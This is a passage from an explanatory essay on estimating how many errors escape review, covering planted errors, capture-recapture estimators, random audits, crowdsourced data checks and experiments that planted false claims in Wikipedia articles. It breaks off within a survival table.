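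If the reviewers find no natural errors, the formula gives an estimate of zero escaped errors, but some may still remain. With d at 0.65, reviewers miss 35% of errors, so they would miss both of two natural errors about 12% of the time and all of three about 4% of the time. At the 95% level, up to two errors may therefore remain. If the detection rate were 0.50, near the bottom of its interval, up to four could remain.

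### How many planted errors a given precision takes

To know a detection rate near d within a margin m, at the 95% level, the editor needs roughly

S = 1.96² × d(1 − d)/m²

planted errors. For a rate near 0.7 and a margin of 0.1, that is 3.84 × 0.21/0.01, or about 81. Halving the margin to 0.05 takes four times as many, about 323.

Even with 81 planted errors, the estimated number of escaped errors is quite uncertain. If reviewers find 70 natural errors and the detection rate is 0.7, the estimate is 30 escaped errors, but a rate of 0.8 would mean 18 and a rate of 0.6 would mean 47. The uncertainty is greater when reviewers miss most errors. At a rate near 0.2, the editor needs only 62 planted errors for the same margin of error in the rate, but the number of escaped errors for each one found could be between about two and nine. In that case, the editor may learn more by improving the review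 than by measuring it more precisely.

Planting eighty-one errors in forty briefings would put about two in each, and reviewers might behave differently if they encountered errors that often. The editor can instead plant the errors over several months and combine the results, as long as the reviewers, their instructions and the kind of briefing stay much the same.

The Air Force report instead starts with the desired precision of the estimated total and calculates how many planted bugs the debugger must find. For a program with about 150 bugs, including the planted ones, the debugger must find about 13 planted bugs to keep the typical error in the estimated total to 20%. A test that catches fewer can be nearly useless. In another of the report's examples, a program has 25 marked bugs and the debugger finds 25 bugs, only four of them marked. The estimated total is 156, but the 90% interval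 runs from 88 to 328.

Planting errors does not always improve the estimate, however. Lloyd, Yip and Chan (1999), in *Estimating the Number of Faults*, compared ways of testing software and found that a few planted faults greatly improved the estimate when testers had found only a small share of the real ones. Planting brought no gain when testers removed faults as they found them and had already found about two thirds, assuming that every detection cost the same. The testers recorded when each fault appeared, so they could estimate how many were left from how much the rate of new finds slowed as they removed faults. Someone who reads a briefing once and hands in a list leaves no such record, so the editor still needs planted errors even when the reviewers are good.

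### Easy errors and hard ones

Differences in how hard errors are to catch are often a bigger problem than chance. Suppose reviewers catch 90% of easy errors and 20% of hard ones. The editor doesn't know the proportion of easy to hard errors in the briefings, and plants 20 of each. The briefings contain 50 easy natural errors and 150 hard ones.

| | Easy | Hard | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted | 20 | 20 | 40 |
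| Planted errors found | 18 | 4 | 22 |
| Detection rate | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.55 |
| Natural errors found | 45 | 30 | 75 |
| Estimated natural total | 50 | 150 | 136 |
| True natural total | 50 | 150 | 200 |

The pooled estimate is 136, so the editor thinks 61 errors have escaped when the true number is 125. The estimate is too low because the reviewers caught 55% of the planted errors but only 37.5% of the natural ones. In general, the pooled estimate equals the true total times the average detection rate for natural errors, divided by the average rate for planted ones. If the briefings had contained 150 easy errors and 50 hard ones, the same planted set would have given an estimate of 264, which is too high.

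Estimating the two groups, or *strata*, separately removes the bias. Dividing the 45 easy errors found by their detection rate of 0.9 gives 50, and dividing the 30 hard errors found by their rate of 0.2 gives 150. These add up to the true total of 200.

Differences in difficulty this large do occur. In *An Efficient Approach for Reviewing Security-Related Aspects in Agile Requirements Specifications* (2020), inspectors looked for planted defects in descriptions of what software should do. Those who used the method being tested found 92.4% of omissions but only 42.6% of incorrect facts, and 60% of defects overall. Inspectors who used another method found 32.2% of the omissions. An editor therefore can't assume that omissions are always harder to find, or use a stratum's detection rate under one review method to predict its rate under another.

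AI reviewers' detection rates vary even more by type of error. Farrag (2026), in *The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review*, planted three kinds of defect in 47 software design documents and gave each document to an AI reviewer three times. The reviewer caught 88.4% of defects visible in the document, 62.4% of cases where the document left out something its developers had decided, and 0.2% of cases where the document contradicted an agreement recorded elsewhere. The last figure is low by design, because Farrag discarded contradictions that a reader could spot without the record. The pooled rate of 50.4% therefore depends heavily on how many of these contradictions the test included, and would be about 75% without them.

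An estimate of the number of escaped errors that ignores difficulty is probably more often too low than too high. *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (2010) cites earlier research finding that people tend to plant simple faults, and suggests that this may be why seeding has estimated the number of easy errors well and the number of hard ones badly. But the hand-planted faults that Andrews and colleagues studied suggest the opposite bias, so the editor should check how difficult the planted errors are rather than assume which way the bias goes.

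Differences in how hard errors are to catch matter more when the review is repeated, because the errors that survive one reading are mostly the hard ones. If every error had a 0.9 chance of detection at each reading, one in 10,000 would survive four readings. *Hazards of optimal proofreading* calculates that in one plausible case, where the chance varies but still averages 0.9, the expected number of remaining errors is 22 times as high. Farrag's results show the same pattern on a smaller scale. The reviewer missed 43 of the 141 omitted decisions all three times. It would have missed about seven or eight if each had been equally easy to catch and the results of each run had been independent.

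Splitting the planted errors into strata leaves fewer in each one, which makes each detection rate less certain. In the hard stratum above, reviewers caught four of the 20 planted errors. The Wilson interval for that rate runs from about 0.08 to 0.42, so the 30 natural errors they found there could come from a total of between 72 and 372. If the editor planted 80 hard errors and reviewers caught 16, the range would narrow to between 100 and 236. The editor should therefore plant more errors in the strata where detection is poor and natural errors are common, even if this makes the planted set look nothing like the natural one. The editor can get a range for the grand total by running the simulation separately for each stratum and adding the results draw by draw.

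Sometimes reviewers catch nothing in a stratum, which leaves no estimate for it. The Air Force report shows how to estimate the total anyway if the editor knows from another source what share of natural errors belongs to each stratum. In its example, easy bugs make up 60% of all bugs and the estimate for them is 1,200, so the estimated total is 1,200/0.6, or 2,000. This estimate depends on the 60% being accurate. For the briefings, the share could come from the thorough check of five documents, though even that check probably missed more hard errors than easy ones.

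Lloyd and colleagues say that testers can sort faults into more uniform groups before or after testing. Sorting afterwards is safe only if the grouping does not depend on what the reviewers found. An editor who defines hard errors as the ones reviewers missed puts all the misses in one group and learns nothing about the natural errors. Better groupings use features that anyone can see in the text, such as whether an error is a wrong figure or a misattributed statement, or whether checking it requires opening another document. These groups will still mix easy and hard errors, so stratifying will reduce the bias but not eliminate it.

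### Errors that share a reviewer or a document

The intervals so far treat the 40 planted errors as independent tests, but they probably aren't. If four reviewers each saw ten planted errors, and one was tired that week, several misses have the same cause. Errors in the same document also share its length, clarity and subject. And a reviewer who catches one wrong date may start checking all the dates. The detection rate can still be right on average, but the editor has less information than 40 independent tests would provide.

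A common correction is to divide the number of planted errors by the *design effect*, 1 + (m − 1)ρ. Here m is the number of planted errors in each cluster, such as those sharing a reviewer or document, and the correlation ρ measures how alike the results within a cluster are. It is 0 if they are independent and 1 if a reviewer always catches everything or nothing. With ten errors per reviewer and a modest ρ of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so the 40 planted errors give about as much information as 21 independent ones. The interval for d widens from 0.50–0.78 to 0.44–0.82. The range for escaped errors widens from 15–53 to about 12–67, before allowing for chance in how many natural errors are caught. With the same ρ, ten reviewers with four planted errors each would have a design effect of only 1.3. Four reviewers are too few to estimate ρ, so the editor should try a few plausible values and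 see how much the range changes.

The editor can also resample whole clusters. A computer draws reviewers at random from the original list, with some appearing more than once and others not at all, keeps each one's results together, and recalculates d. Repeating this a few thousand times gives a spread of values that shows how uncertain d is. Farrag did this with documents, using 2,000 resamples. The resampled values of d can replace the beta distribution in the first step of the simulation. The method needs a reasonable number of clusters, though, and with only four reviewers it would probably give too narrow a range.

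Kwon's experiment shows how much clustering can change a conclusion. Each version of the system reviewed the same eight pieces of code three times, and each piece had a planted defect. One version caught the defect in 22 of 24 runs and another in 14 of 24. If the runs are treated as independent, the p-value is 0.017, meaning that a difference this large would rarely arise by chance between equally good versions. But repeated runs on the same code tended to agree. In 21 of 32 combinations of code and version, the system caught the defect every time or never. When Kwon treated each piece of code as one unit, the p-value rose to 0.0625, above the usual threshold of 0.05. Kwon concludes that a clear answer would take 12 to 25 pieces of code, and that more runs on the same eight would not help. Similarly, the editor learns more from a new reviewer or a new briefing than from another planted error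 in a briefing that already has several.

Natural errors cluster as well. If an AI system misreads one report and repeats the false figure in nine briefings, a reviewer who recognises it will catch several copies, and one who doesn't will miss them all. The second step of the simulation assumes that reviewers catch each natural error independently, so its range would be too narrow here. One remedy is to count the repeated figure as a single error, provided the editor counts planted errors the same way. The result is then an estimate of the number of distinct mistakes, each of which may appear in several places.

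### False alarms in the count of natural errors

Each false alarm that the editor counts as a natural error adds 1/d to the estimated total, where d is the detection rate. At a detection rate of 0.65, that is about one and a half errors. If the editor counted eight false alarms along with the 52 real errors found, the estimated total would rise from 80 to 92, and the estimated number of escaped errors from 28 to 32. At a detection rate of 0.2, each false alarm would add five errors to the estimated total, four of them counted as escaped.

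Two reviewers often object to the same sentence, so the editor should first merge duplicates to avoid inflating n. How often reviewers overlap can also provide a separate estimate of the missed errors. When there are too many objections to check them all, the editor can check a random sample and multiply n by the share that are real. If 45 of 50 sampled objections are real, 500 objections represent about 450 natural errors. The simulation should let this share vary, because it too is estimated from a sample.

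If the checker instead throws out every objection that is hard to prove, n will be too low, and the discarded objections may well include the subtler errors. The editor can keep a separate list of unresolved objections and calculate the estimate with and without them.

Confirming findings matters most when the reviewer is an AI system that produces long lists. The document-only reviewer in Farrag's experiment reported an average of 23 findings per document, about 18 of which matched no planted defect. Farrag notes that these may be genuine problems, but nobody judged whether they were correct. At a detection rate of 75%, the reviewer would have missed about six more natural defects per document if all 18 were real, or three if only half were.

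## Estimating misses from overlapping reviews and second audits

Planting errors is sometimes impossible or too risky. The review may be over before anyone asks how many errors it missed, or the text may already be public, and a planted falsehood could mislead readers. In medical records, a single planted error that nobody removed could do more harm than the estimate is worth. Planting also works badly when nobody can write convincing errors. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) cites an argument by John Musa and colleagues that planting defects gives inaccurate estimates because planted defects are much easier to find than natural ones.

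The editor can instead have several people review the same text independently and compare their lists. Or the editor can take a random sample of what the reviewers passed and have someone check it much more thoroughly.

### What two reviewers' lists show

Suppose reviewer A finds 30 errors in a set of briefings, reviewer B finds 24, and 18 are on both lists. B's list can stand in for a set of planted errors. A caught 18 of the 24, a detection rate of 0.75, so A's 30 errors imply a total of 30/0.75, or 40. Starting from A's list gives the same answer, because B caught 18 of A's 30 and 24/0.6 is also 40. In general,

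N = (A's finds × B's finds) / (finds in common).

Together the reviewers found 30 + 24 − 18 = 36 different errors, so about four escaped them both.

El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, derive the formula from a table of who found what. Of the errors that inspector A found, inspector B caught 18 and missed 12. B also caught six errors that A missed. If A finding an error has no bearing on whether B finds it, B should have the same ratio of missed to caught errors among those A missed, which gives an estimate of 6 × 12/18, or four, errors that both missed.

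Biologists call this the Lincoln-Petersen estimate and use it to count animals. They catch, mark and release some animals, then check what share of a later catch is marked, so the method is also called *capture-recapture*. Briand and colleagues credit S. Basin with applying it to two software testers in 1973, while the Air Force report credits M. Hyman with a similar idea.

The formula is biased when the counts are small, and it divides by zero when the lists have nothing in common. Douglas Chapman's correction avoids both problems by adding one to each count and subtracting one at the end:

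N = (31 × 25)/19 − 1 = 39.8.

The standard error for these counts is about 2.8, so chance alone could put the true total as high as about 45.

But suppose the briefings also contain 20 errors that neither reviewer could have found, perhaps because checking them requires a document that neither could open. A still finds 30 errors and B finds 24, with 18 on both lists, so the estimate is still 40. The true total is now 60, and 24 errors have escaped instead of four. No formula that uses only the lists can distinguish the two cases, because the lists are the same in both.

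### Shared blind spots and divided labour

Errors that nobody can see are the extreme case of a common problem, which is that some errors are harder to find than others. In the earlier example, a reviewer catches 90% of 50 easy errors and 20% of 150 hard ones. Two such reviewers would each find about 75 errors, with 46 or 47 in common. The formula would then give a total of about 121, when the true total is 200. The editor would think that about 17 errors had escaped both reviewers, when about 96 had. This can happen even if the reviewers never talk to each other, because both find most of the easy errors and so their lists overlap heavily.

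The bias gets worse if the reviewers confer. If B reads A's list of 30 errors first, agrees with all of them and adds six, B's list has 36 errors and shares 30 with A's. The formula then estimates a total of 36, which implies that the reviewers missed nothing.

Dividing the work between reviewers has the opposite effect and makes the estimate too high. Suppose a text contains 40 wrong figures and 40 misattributed statements. Reviewer A catches 80% of the wrong figures but only 20% of the misattributions, and reviewer B does the reverse. Each finds 40 errors, but they have only about 13 in common, so the estimate is about 125 when the true total is 80. An editor who wants a good estimate should therefore give both reviewers the same instructions, even though splitting the work might catch more errors.

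Reviewers A and B can differ in skill without biasing the estimate. B can even find half as many errors as A, as long as the errors A finds are no easier or harder for B to find than the errors A misses.

Sloppy records can also distort the result. If three of the 18 shared errors are worded differently on the two lists and the editor fails to match them, the overlap falls to 15 and the estimate rises to 48. In the data Briand and colleagues had, two people had merged the lists because inspectors sometimes reported the same defect in different places. False alarms also raise the estimate. Five on each list, none of them shared, would increase it from 40 to about 56.

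### More reviewers and unequal errors

With more reviewers, the editor can drop the assumption that all errors are equally hard to find. Biologists classify the available models by what can vary. In model M0, all reviewers are equally skilled and all errors are equally hard to find. In Mt, which includes the Lincoln-Petersen and Chapman estimates, reviewers can differ in skill. The t stands for time, because animals are easier to catch on some days than on others. In Mh, errors can differ in difficulty. In Mth, both can vary, and the chance that a reviewer finds an error is the reviewer's skill multiplied by the error's ease of detection.

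The statistician Anne Chao devised estimators for several of these models. They rely on the idea that if many errors appear on only one list, others probably appear on none. Her 1987 estimator for Mh adds f₁²/(2f₂) to the number of errors found, where f₁ is the number that exactly one reviewer found and f₂ the number that exactly two found. Suppose four reviewers find 40 different errors, 12 of them on one list and nine on two. The estimate of missed errors is 144/18, or eight.

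The *jackknife*, another estimator for Mh, in its simplest form estimates the number of missed errors as f₁ × (k − 1)/k, where k is the number of reviewers. Here that gives 12 × 3/4, or nine. For reviewers A and B, where 18 errors were found by only one reviewer and 18 by both, both estimators give nine missed errors, compared with four from Lincoln-Petersen. Changing the model more than doubles the estimate, and two lists don't contain enough information to show which model is right.

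None of these models allows for reviewers who influence each other or specialise. In *Estimating the number of undetected software errors via the correlated capture–recapture model*, Chun (2006) proposed an estimate based on the reviewers' correlation matrix, a table of how closely each pair's results agree. Chun reports that in a numerical analysis it outperformed traditional models that assume independence. An approach like this needs at least three reviewers to work from the lists alone. Two reviewers give only three counts (A alone, B alone, and both), which can't determine four unknowns: the total, the two detection rates and the correlation. Three reviewers give seven counts, but the 20 errors that nobody could see would appear in none of them.

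### Tests on real inspections

To test these estimates, researchers need documents whose errors are already known. Briand and colleagues used data from NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, where software professionals had inspected eight documents describing what a program should do. Each document contained 15 to 29 known defects, all real mistakes from its development that the experimenters had put back in. Six to eight people inspected each document alone. Briand and colleagues then grouped these inspectors into every possible team of a given size and compared the estimate from each team's combined lists with the true total.

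Most estimates were too low, especially for small teams. The table shows the median error in the estimated total.

| Estimator | Two inspectors | Three inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| M0, everything equal | −36% | −28% |
| Mt, maximum likelihood (Lincoln-Petersen for two) | −45% | −34% |
| Mh, jackknife | −52% | −28% |

An editor's estimate of how many errors escaped will be off by an even larger percentage than these figures suggest. If reviewers find 20 of 30 errors and the estimated total is 24, the total is 20% too low. But the editor would expect four escaped errors instead of ten, which is 60% too low.

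With four or more inspectors, the jackknife's median error was within the 20% that Briand and colleagues considered acceptable, though estimates still varied a lot between teams. Chao's estimators were often closer to the truth on average, but were occasionally far too high, in one case about 15 times the true total. Allowing for differences between defects clearly improved the estimates. It helped much less to allow for differences between inspectors, perhaps because the inspectors were experienced professionals in a mature organisation. Briand and colleagues recommend the jackknife with at least four inspectors.

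They also tried to correct the bias by scaling the estimates up. If past estimates had a median error of −45%, dividing a new one by 0.55 should bring it close to the truth. But the division also magnifies random variation, and for pairs of inspectors it roughly tripled the variance. Estimates that had been far too low stayed too low, while those that had been nearly right became too high, and a team can't tell from its own lists which case applies to its document.

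### Deciding whether to review again

A biased estimate can still lead to the right decision when an editor only needs to decide whether to order another review. Suppose the editor wants each review to find at least 57% of the errors, the average El-Emam and Laitenberger give for inspections of computer code. If reviewers found 20 of 30 errors but the estimated total is 24, the review seems to have found 83% of the errors when it really found 67%. Both figures are above 57%, so the editor would correctly decide not to order another review.

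This was El-Emam and Laitenberger's case for using estimates from only two inspectors. Both had co-written an earlier version of the NASA study, *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections* (Briand, El Emam and colleagues, 1997), which had rejected such estimates. Their new study simulated inspections of a document with 30 defects. They varied the inspectors' skill, how hard the defects were to find, and the mix of easy and hard ones, and simulated 1,000 inspections for each of the 48 combinations.

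Chapman's estimate was the only one they recommended. It always gave an answer. Lincoln-Petersen failed in more than 900 of the 1,000 inspections in five of the combinations because the inspectors' findings did not overlap. But Chapman's median error was negative in 47 of the 48 combinations and zero in the other, and it was within 20% in only 16 of them.

The decisions were somewhat better. El-Emam and Laitenberger compared them with those of an organisation that never orders a second inspection, which they say is close to normal practice. With the 57% standard, following Chapman's estimate led to the right decision more often than never reinspecting in 39 combinations, less often in eight and equally often in one. In those eight, inspectors usually met the standard, so most of the wrong decisions were to order an unnecessary second inspection.

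Never reinspecting is a weak baseline, though. Chapman's estimate led to the right decision at least 70% of the time in only eight of the 48 combinations. With a stricter standard of 70% of defects found, it reached that rate in 16. El-Emam and Laitenberger admit that accuracy was often below 70%, and that relying on bias and imprecision to produce correct decisions is unsatisfying.

With the 57% standard, Chapman's estimate did worst when both inspectors were skilled but two thirds of the defects were very hard to find. Nearly every document needed another inspection, but the inspectors had mostly found the same easy defects, and the estimate led to the right decision only 2% of the time. It did almost as badly with very weak inspectors. When each had only a 3% chance of finding any given defect, every document needed another inspection, but the estimate led to that decision only 5% of the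 time. If A finds one error and B finds none, the formula gives (2 × 1)/1 − 1, or one error in total, so the review appears to have missed nothing. An editor therefore shouldn't take a low estimate from two nearly empty lists as a sign that the text is clean.

The studies disagree partly because they used different tests. The NASA results are a good reason not to rely on two reviewers to estimate how many errors escaped. Two reviewers' lists are still better than nothing for deciding whether to review again, especially if the editor treats a high estimate as a reason for another review but doesn't publish just because the estimate is low.

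The usual alternatives have problems too. An organisation can compare the number of errors found with its historical average, but a low count could mean either that there were few errors or that reviewers missed many. Reviewers given a minimum number of errors to find are tempted to stop when they reach it. Briand and colleagues mention another study in which professional inspectors guessed what share of the defects they had found, with a median error of zero. Asking reviewers to guess takes little time, and a large gap between their guess and the estimate is worth investigating.

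### Undetected errors as unseen species

Datasets are often too large for any reviewer to read in full, so organisations pay many online workers to check small parts of them. These workers miss some errors and also raise false alarms. Chung, Krishnan and Kraska (2017), in *A Data Quality Metric (DQM)*, estimate how many errors remain with a method for estimating the number of species, including those nobody has seen. They treat each erroneous record as a species and each worker's marking of it as an error as a sighting.

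Every worker gets a random selection of records and marks each one as an error or as clean. Let c be the number of different records marked as errors, n the total number of error marks, and f₁ the number of records marked exactly once. The basic estimate, which Chao and Shen-Ming Lee published in 1992, is

N = c/(1 − f₁/n).

The fraction f₁/n estimates the chance that the next error marked will be one that hasn't been marked before. A further term raises the estimate if some errors are marked much more often than others.

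Chung and colleagues simulated 1,000 pairs of records, 100 of which were duplicates. Workers judged 20 random pairs at a time and recognised 90% of the duplicates they saw. After 100 such tasks, they had made 180 error marks and found 83 duplicates, 30 of which had been marked only once. The formula estimates the total number of duplicates as 83/(1 − 30/180), or 99.6, very close to the true total of 100.

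They then let workers wrongly mark 1% of the clean pairs as duplicates. This added 19 false duplicates and raised the number of pairs with only one mark to 46. The estimated total rose to about 131, implying that 29 duplicates remained when the real number was 17. Even a 1% false-alarm rate matters because so few pairs are duplicates. Errors marked by only one worker are the best evidence that more errors remain unseen, but they are also the most likely to be false alarms.

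One remedy is to count only records that a majority of workers call errors, and to treat records with two marks as having one. This makes the estimate less sensitive to false alarms. However, someone has to choose how far to shift the counts, and the estimate may never converge to the true number.

Chung and colleagues prefer an estimator called SWITCH, which predicts how many more times the majority verdicts will change. Every record starts out as clean. Its verdict switches if the first worker marks it as an error, and whenever later votes produce a tie. Each new switch counts as a species seen once, and each later vote that leaves the verdict unchanged counts as another sighting of that switch. If few switches have been followed by such votes, more are probably still to come. The species formula estimates the total number of switches, and subtracting those that have already happened gives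 the number still expected.

SWITCH then uses these expected switches to adjust the current count of errors. If the majority's count has been rising as votes come in, SWITCH adds the expected changes from clean to error to correct for missed errors. If the count has been falling, it subtracts the expected changes from error to clean to correct for false alarms.

Chung and colleagues tested SWITCH with workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, who had to pass a qualification test and earned three cents for each task of ten records. In a list of restaurants, software had narrowed the possible duplicates to 1,264 pairs, of which 12 were real. The workers wrongly marked many pairs as duplicates, so the majority-vote count started too high and then fell. SWITCH's estimate stayed close to the true number and reached it with fewer tasks than the majority-vote count did.

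In a set of 13,022 pairs of products from Amazon and Google, 607 were duplicates, and workers mostly erred by missing them. SWITCH again gave the closest estimate. The version that shifted the counts did reasonably well at first but became much worse after about 1,200 tasks, because several workers had made the same mistake on a few difficult pairs. In a set of 1,000 home addresses, 90 were malformed, and workers both missed errors and raised false alarms. SWITCH overestimated early, then converged on the true number as workers corrected the false alarms.

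Chung and colleagues present these comparisons as curves, so it is easier to see which method did best than how large its error was. In simulations without false alarms, the basic species formula did better than SWITCH. With false alarms, the formula strongly overestimated the number of errors, while SWITCH remained accurate. They also say that SWITCH needed about as many tasks as having three workers check every record in a sample, so assigning records at random added little work.

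The method assumes that the majority of workers would eventually be right about every record. If six workers in ten would overlook a subtle error, hiring more of them makes the wrong verdict more likely, and SWITCH will not count the error among those missed. Chung and colleagues acknowledge that SWITCH can't estimate how many very hard-to-detect errors remain. An error can also escape if the software that selects records never shows it to the workers. To guard against this, Chung and colleagues suggest drawing some of the records for review, about 10% in their experiments, from those the software classified as settled.

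### Checking a random sample of what passed

The simplest way to look for escaped errors is to draw a random sample of the claims that reviewers passed and give it to someone with more time, more expertise or better access to the sources. Suppose the forty briefings contain 4,000 claims, and the reviewers correctly rejected 52 and passed the other 3,948. An auditor traces 300 of the passed claims to their original documents and finds three errors. That is 1% of the sample, which suggests that about 39 errors escaped. The 95% Wilson interval runs from 0.34% to 2.9%, or about 13 to 114 errors. This range is wider than the 11 to 59 or so estimated by planting 40 errors, but the audit doesn't require planted errors to resemble natural ones or reviewers to be independent.

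If the auditor finds no errors in the 300 claims, the rule of three puts the upper limit on the error rate at 3/300, or 1%. Up to about 39 errors may have escaped, which is more than the 28 estimated from planting. To lower that limit to ten errors, the auditor would have to check about 1,000 claims, a quarter of everything the reviewers passed, and find no errors.

Chung and colleagues considered this method for datasets and rejected it, partly because errors can be rare. Only 106 of the 367,653 possible pairs in the restaurant data were duplicates. A random 2% sample would contain about 7,300 pairs but only about two duplicates, and each one found would add 50 to the estimate, so the result would depend heavily on chance.

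An editor can use a limited budget better by checking a larger share of the claims that seem most likely to be wrong. If the editor checks one in three statistics and one in thirty other claims, each wrong statistic found counts as three errors in the estimate, and each other error counts as thirty. The editor still has to check some of the claims that seem safe, because otherwise there is no way to estimate from the audit how many of them are wrong.

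Chung and colleagues also ask how anyone can know that the audited sample is free of errors. The stronger check will miss some errors too. If the auditor catches 80% of the errors in the sample, the editor should divide by 0.8, which raises the estimate from 39 to about 49. The upper limit after a clean audit rises by the same proportion.

False alarms can matter even more. An auditor who wrongly rejects 1% of correct claims would report about three errors in a sample of 300 that contained none. If the editor knows both rates, the corrected share of errors is

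(share rejected − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate).

If the auditor rejects 2% of the sample, the estimate is 0.01/0.79, or about 1.3%. Having a third person confirm each reported error is usually easier, because there should be only a few, but this check doesn't cover the errors the auditor missed.

The editor can estimate the auditor's detection rate by mixing in errors that the first reviewers caught, with their original wording and no sign of the earlier verdict. If the auditor catches 40 of 50, the estimated rate is 0.8. This is probably too high, because the errors that the reviewers missed are likely to be harder to catch. An auditor who has the same sources and habits as the reviewers will probably miss many of the same errors, so checking differently matters more than spending longer.

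### Comparing the cost of planting

These methods fail for different reasons and require different kinds of work.

| Method | Extra work | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Planting | Writing, checking and removing the errors | Reviewers catch planted and natural errors at the same rate |
| Overlapping reviews | At least one more full review, and matching the lists | Errors that one reviewer finds are no easier for the others |
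| Second audit | A thorough check of several hundred items | The auditor is nearly always right, or the editor knows how often not |

Lloyd and colleagues compared planting faults with a form of recapture in software testing. In a *removal* design, testers fix each fault when it first causes a failure. In a *recapture* design, they also insert a counter that records every later visit to that fault. Testers can use these repeat visits, much as they would use planted faults, to estimate how often faults tend to turn up. With 400 real faults and none planted, the theoretical standard error of the recapture estimate fell from 137 to about 24 as the average number of visits per fault rose from 0.2 to 1.

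Once testers had found about two thirds of the faults, removal was better than recapture. This result and the finding that planting gains nothing by that point both assume that every detection takes the same effort, whether the fault is new, known or planted. Under that assumption, finding planted faults uses effort that testers could have spent finding real ones.

Most of the work in reviewing a document is reading it, so a reviewer who is already reading a briefing spends little extra time noting a planted error. A computer can count repeat finds with little effort, but in document review this requires another person to read the whole text. Planting errors may well take less time than a second review, provided that writing and removing them doesn't take too long, so the editor shouldn't conclude that planting is pointless once reviewers catch two thirds of the errors.

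An editor who uses two reviewers can plant errors to test whether they tend to miss the same ones. Suppose that, of 40 planted errors, A catches 26, B catches 24, and 20 of these are caught by both. The overlap formula estimates a total of about 31 errors instead of 40. Both reviewers missed ten of the planted errors, whereas independent reviewers with the same detection rates would both have missed about six. Unless chance explains the difference, an overlap estimate of the natural errors is probably too low as well. The editor could multiply it by 40/31, but only if the reviewers are as prone to missing the same natural errors as they are to missing the same planted ones.

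## Planting false claims in a live public source

Readers may see an error planted in a Wikipedia article at any moment, whereas a briefing can be held back until someone has removed its planted errors. Almost anyone can change a Wikipedia article, and review never finishes, since an editor may correct a sentence two minutes or ten years after it was added. People who test Wikipedia therefore usually measure how long errors survive. Several have done this by planting false claims in real articles, and their results seem at first to contradict one another.

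### From three hours to several months

In 2004 a writer at the technology site Techdirt challenged Al Fasoldt, a journalist who had disparaged Wikipedia, to change an item and see whether anyone noticed. Fasoldt dismissed the idea, but Alexander Halavais, who then taught at the State University of New York at Buffalo, tried it. According to CommerceNet, he made 13 changes to 13 articles, some obvious and some subtle, and planned to wait a couple of weeks before fixing whatever editors had missed. For example, he wrote that Frederick Douglass had lived in Syracuse for four years and that the Disney film *The Rescuers Down Under* had won an Oscar for film editing. Editors removed all 13 changes within three hours, which Route Fifty's *Wikipedia comes clean quick* (2006) took as a good sign for projects that depend on volunteers.

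In November and December 2007, the philosopher P.D. Magnus planted false claims, which he called fibs, in Wikipedia articles about philosophers. Each was a sentence or two long, and he removed any that remained after 48 hours. *On Trusting Wikipedia* (Magnus, 2009) reports an adjusted result of 10 out of 28 fibs (36%) corrected or flagged by editors. Between July and November 2022, he reused 33 of the fibs word for word. Editors corrected 12 of them (36%) within 48 hours, according to the extract in *Readers prefer ChatGPT over Wikipedia* (Bayer, 2023).

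The match is partly luck. The 95% Wilson interval is 21% to 54% for the first test and 22% to 53% for the second, so two tests of this size could miss a large rise or fall in the true rate over 15 years. Magnus also calls the original methods crude.

In 2015, Gregory Kohs, a persistent critic of Wikipedia, reported on a months-long test in which he put false information into 30 of its articles. In 63% of cases, the information remained for weeks or months. Durusau (2015), in *Most misinformation inserted into Wikipedia may persist*, quotes his examples. One article said Ecuadorian students led hiking tours of the Galapagos in three-piece suits, and another blamed the pain of inflammation on the body's release of rhyolite, a volcanic rock. Those two claims and a third, about injuries from an early paper-bag machine, had remained for more than six weeks on pages with over 125,000 views.

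### When one find exposes the rest

Halavais made all his changes from a single account. According to Magnus, a Wikipedia user noticed that the account had made bad changes and undid all of them. Magnus calls this an *association effect*, because noticing one false claim led the user to remove the others from the same account.

If editors had found the 13 claims independently, we could infer from the perfect score, at the 95% confidence level, that they catch at least 79% of such claims within three hours. But if finding one claim leads editors to all the others, they could get a perfect score by noticing just one. Even if each claim had only a 10% chance of being noticed, the chance of noticing at least one would be 1 − 0.9¹³, or about 75%. The test is therefore good evidence of how well Wikipedia deals with a careless vandal, but it provides very little evidence about whether editors would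 catch an isolated false sentence.

Magnus planted his fibs in a way meant to reduce this effect, but he didn't eliminate it. His paper *Fibs in the Wikipedia* lists each fib from the 2007 test and what became of it. A recount of that list gives 36 fibs. Within 48 hours, editors had reverted 15 and flagged three as doubtful, and the other 18 were still in place.

Nine of the 15 reversions came in three runs, each the work of one editor:

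- One editor removed a story that a wild dog had mauled the young Kierkegaard, after two minutes, and a fib about John Stuart Mill's mistresses after nine. Magnus waited about an hour and a half and put a different fib in the Mill article to see how diligent this editor was. The same editor removed that one too, with a final warning.
- Another removed fibs about George Santayana, Norman Malcolm and Thomas Hill Green, each about five hours after Magnus had added it.
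- A third, who mostly patrolled for vandalism, removed fibs about Carl Hempel, Montaigne and Thomas Aquinas, each after 43 or 44 minutes.

If each run counts as one detection, editors made nine independent reversions, or 12 detections including the flags. Clustering affects any detection rate, and it is severe here. The raw list gives a rate of 18 out of 36 (50%). Keeping one fib from each run lowers the rate to 12 out of 30 (40%), and leaving out the runs lowers it to 9 out of 27 (33%). Magnus's figure of 36% also adjusts for other factors.

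The list also shows that editors can remove a fib without recognising it as false. The editor who deleted a fib about Martin Heidegger's nickname explained that it gave undue weight to something trivial. The one who removed Michel Foucault's imaginary paintings sent a scripted warning about adding content without a reliable source. Both editors might have removed a true sentence just as quickly. To measure how often such false alarms happen, a tester would also have to add some true but unsourced sentences.

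### Claims that outlast the test

Magnus removed any fib that was still standing after 48 hours, so we know only that it lasted at least that long. Someone might have corrected it later. Statisticians call such an observation *censored*. Medical researchers face the same problem when a trial ends while some patients are still alive. They handle it with *survival analysis*, which uses the time each patient is known to have lived without guessing how much longer they will live.

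The first step is to follow the whole group and record how many remain at each stage. This is what happened to the 36 fibs, counting both reversions and flags as the end of a fib's survival:

| Time since planting | Standing at the start | Reverted or flagged | Standing at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hour | 36 | 6 | 30 (83%) |
| 1 to 6 hours | 30 | 8 | 22 (61%) |
| 6 to 24 hours | 22 | 3 | 19 (53%) |
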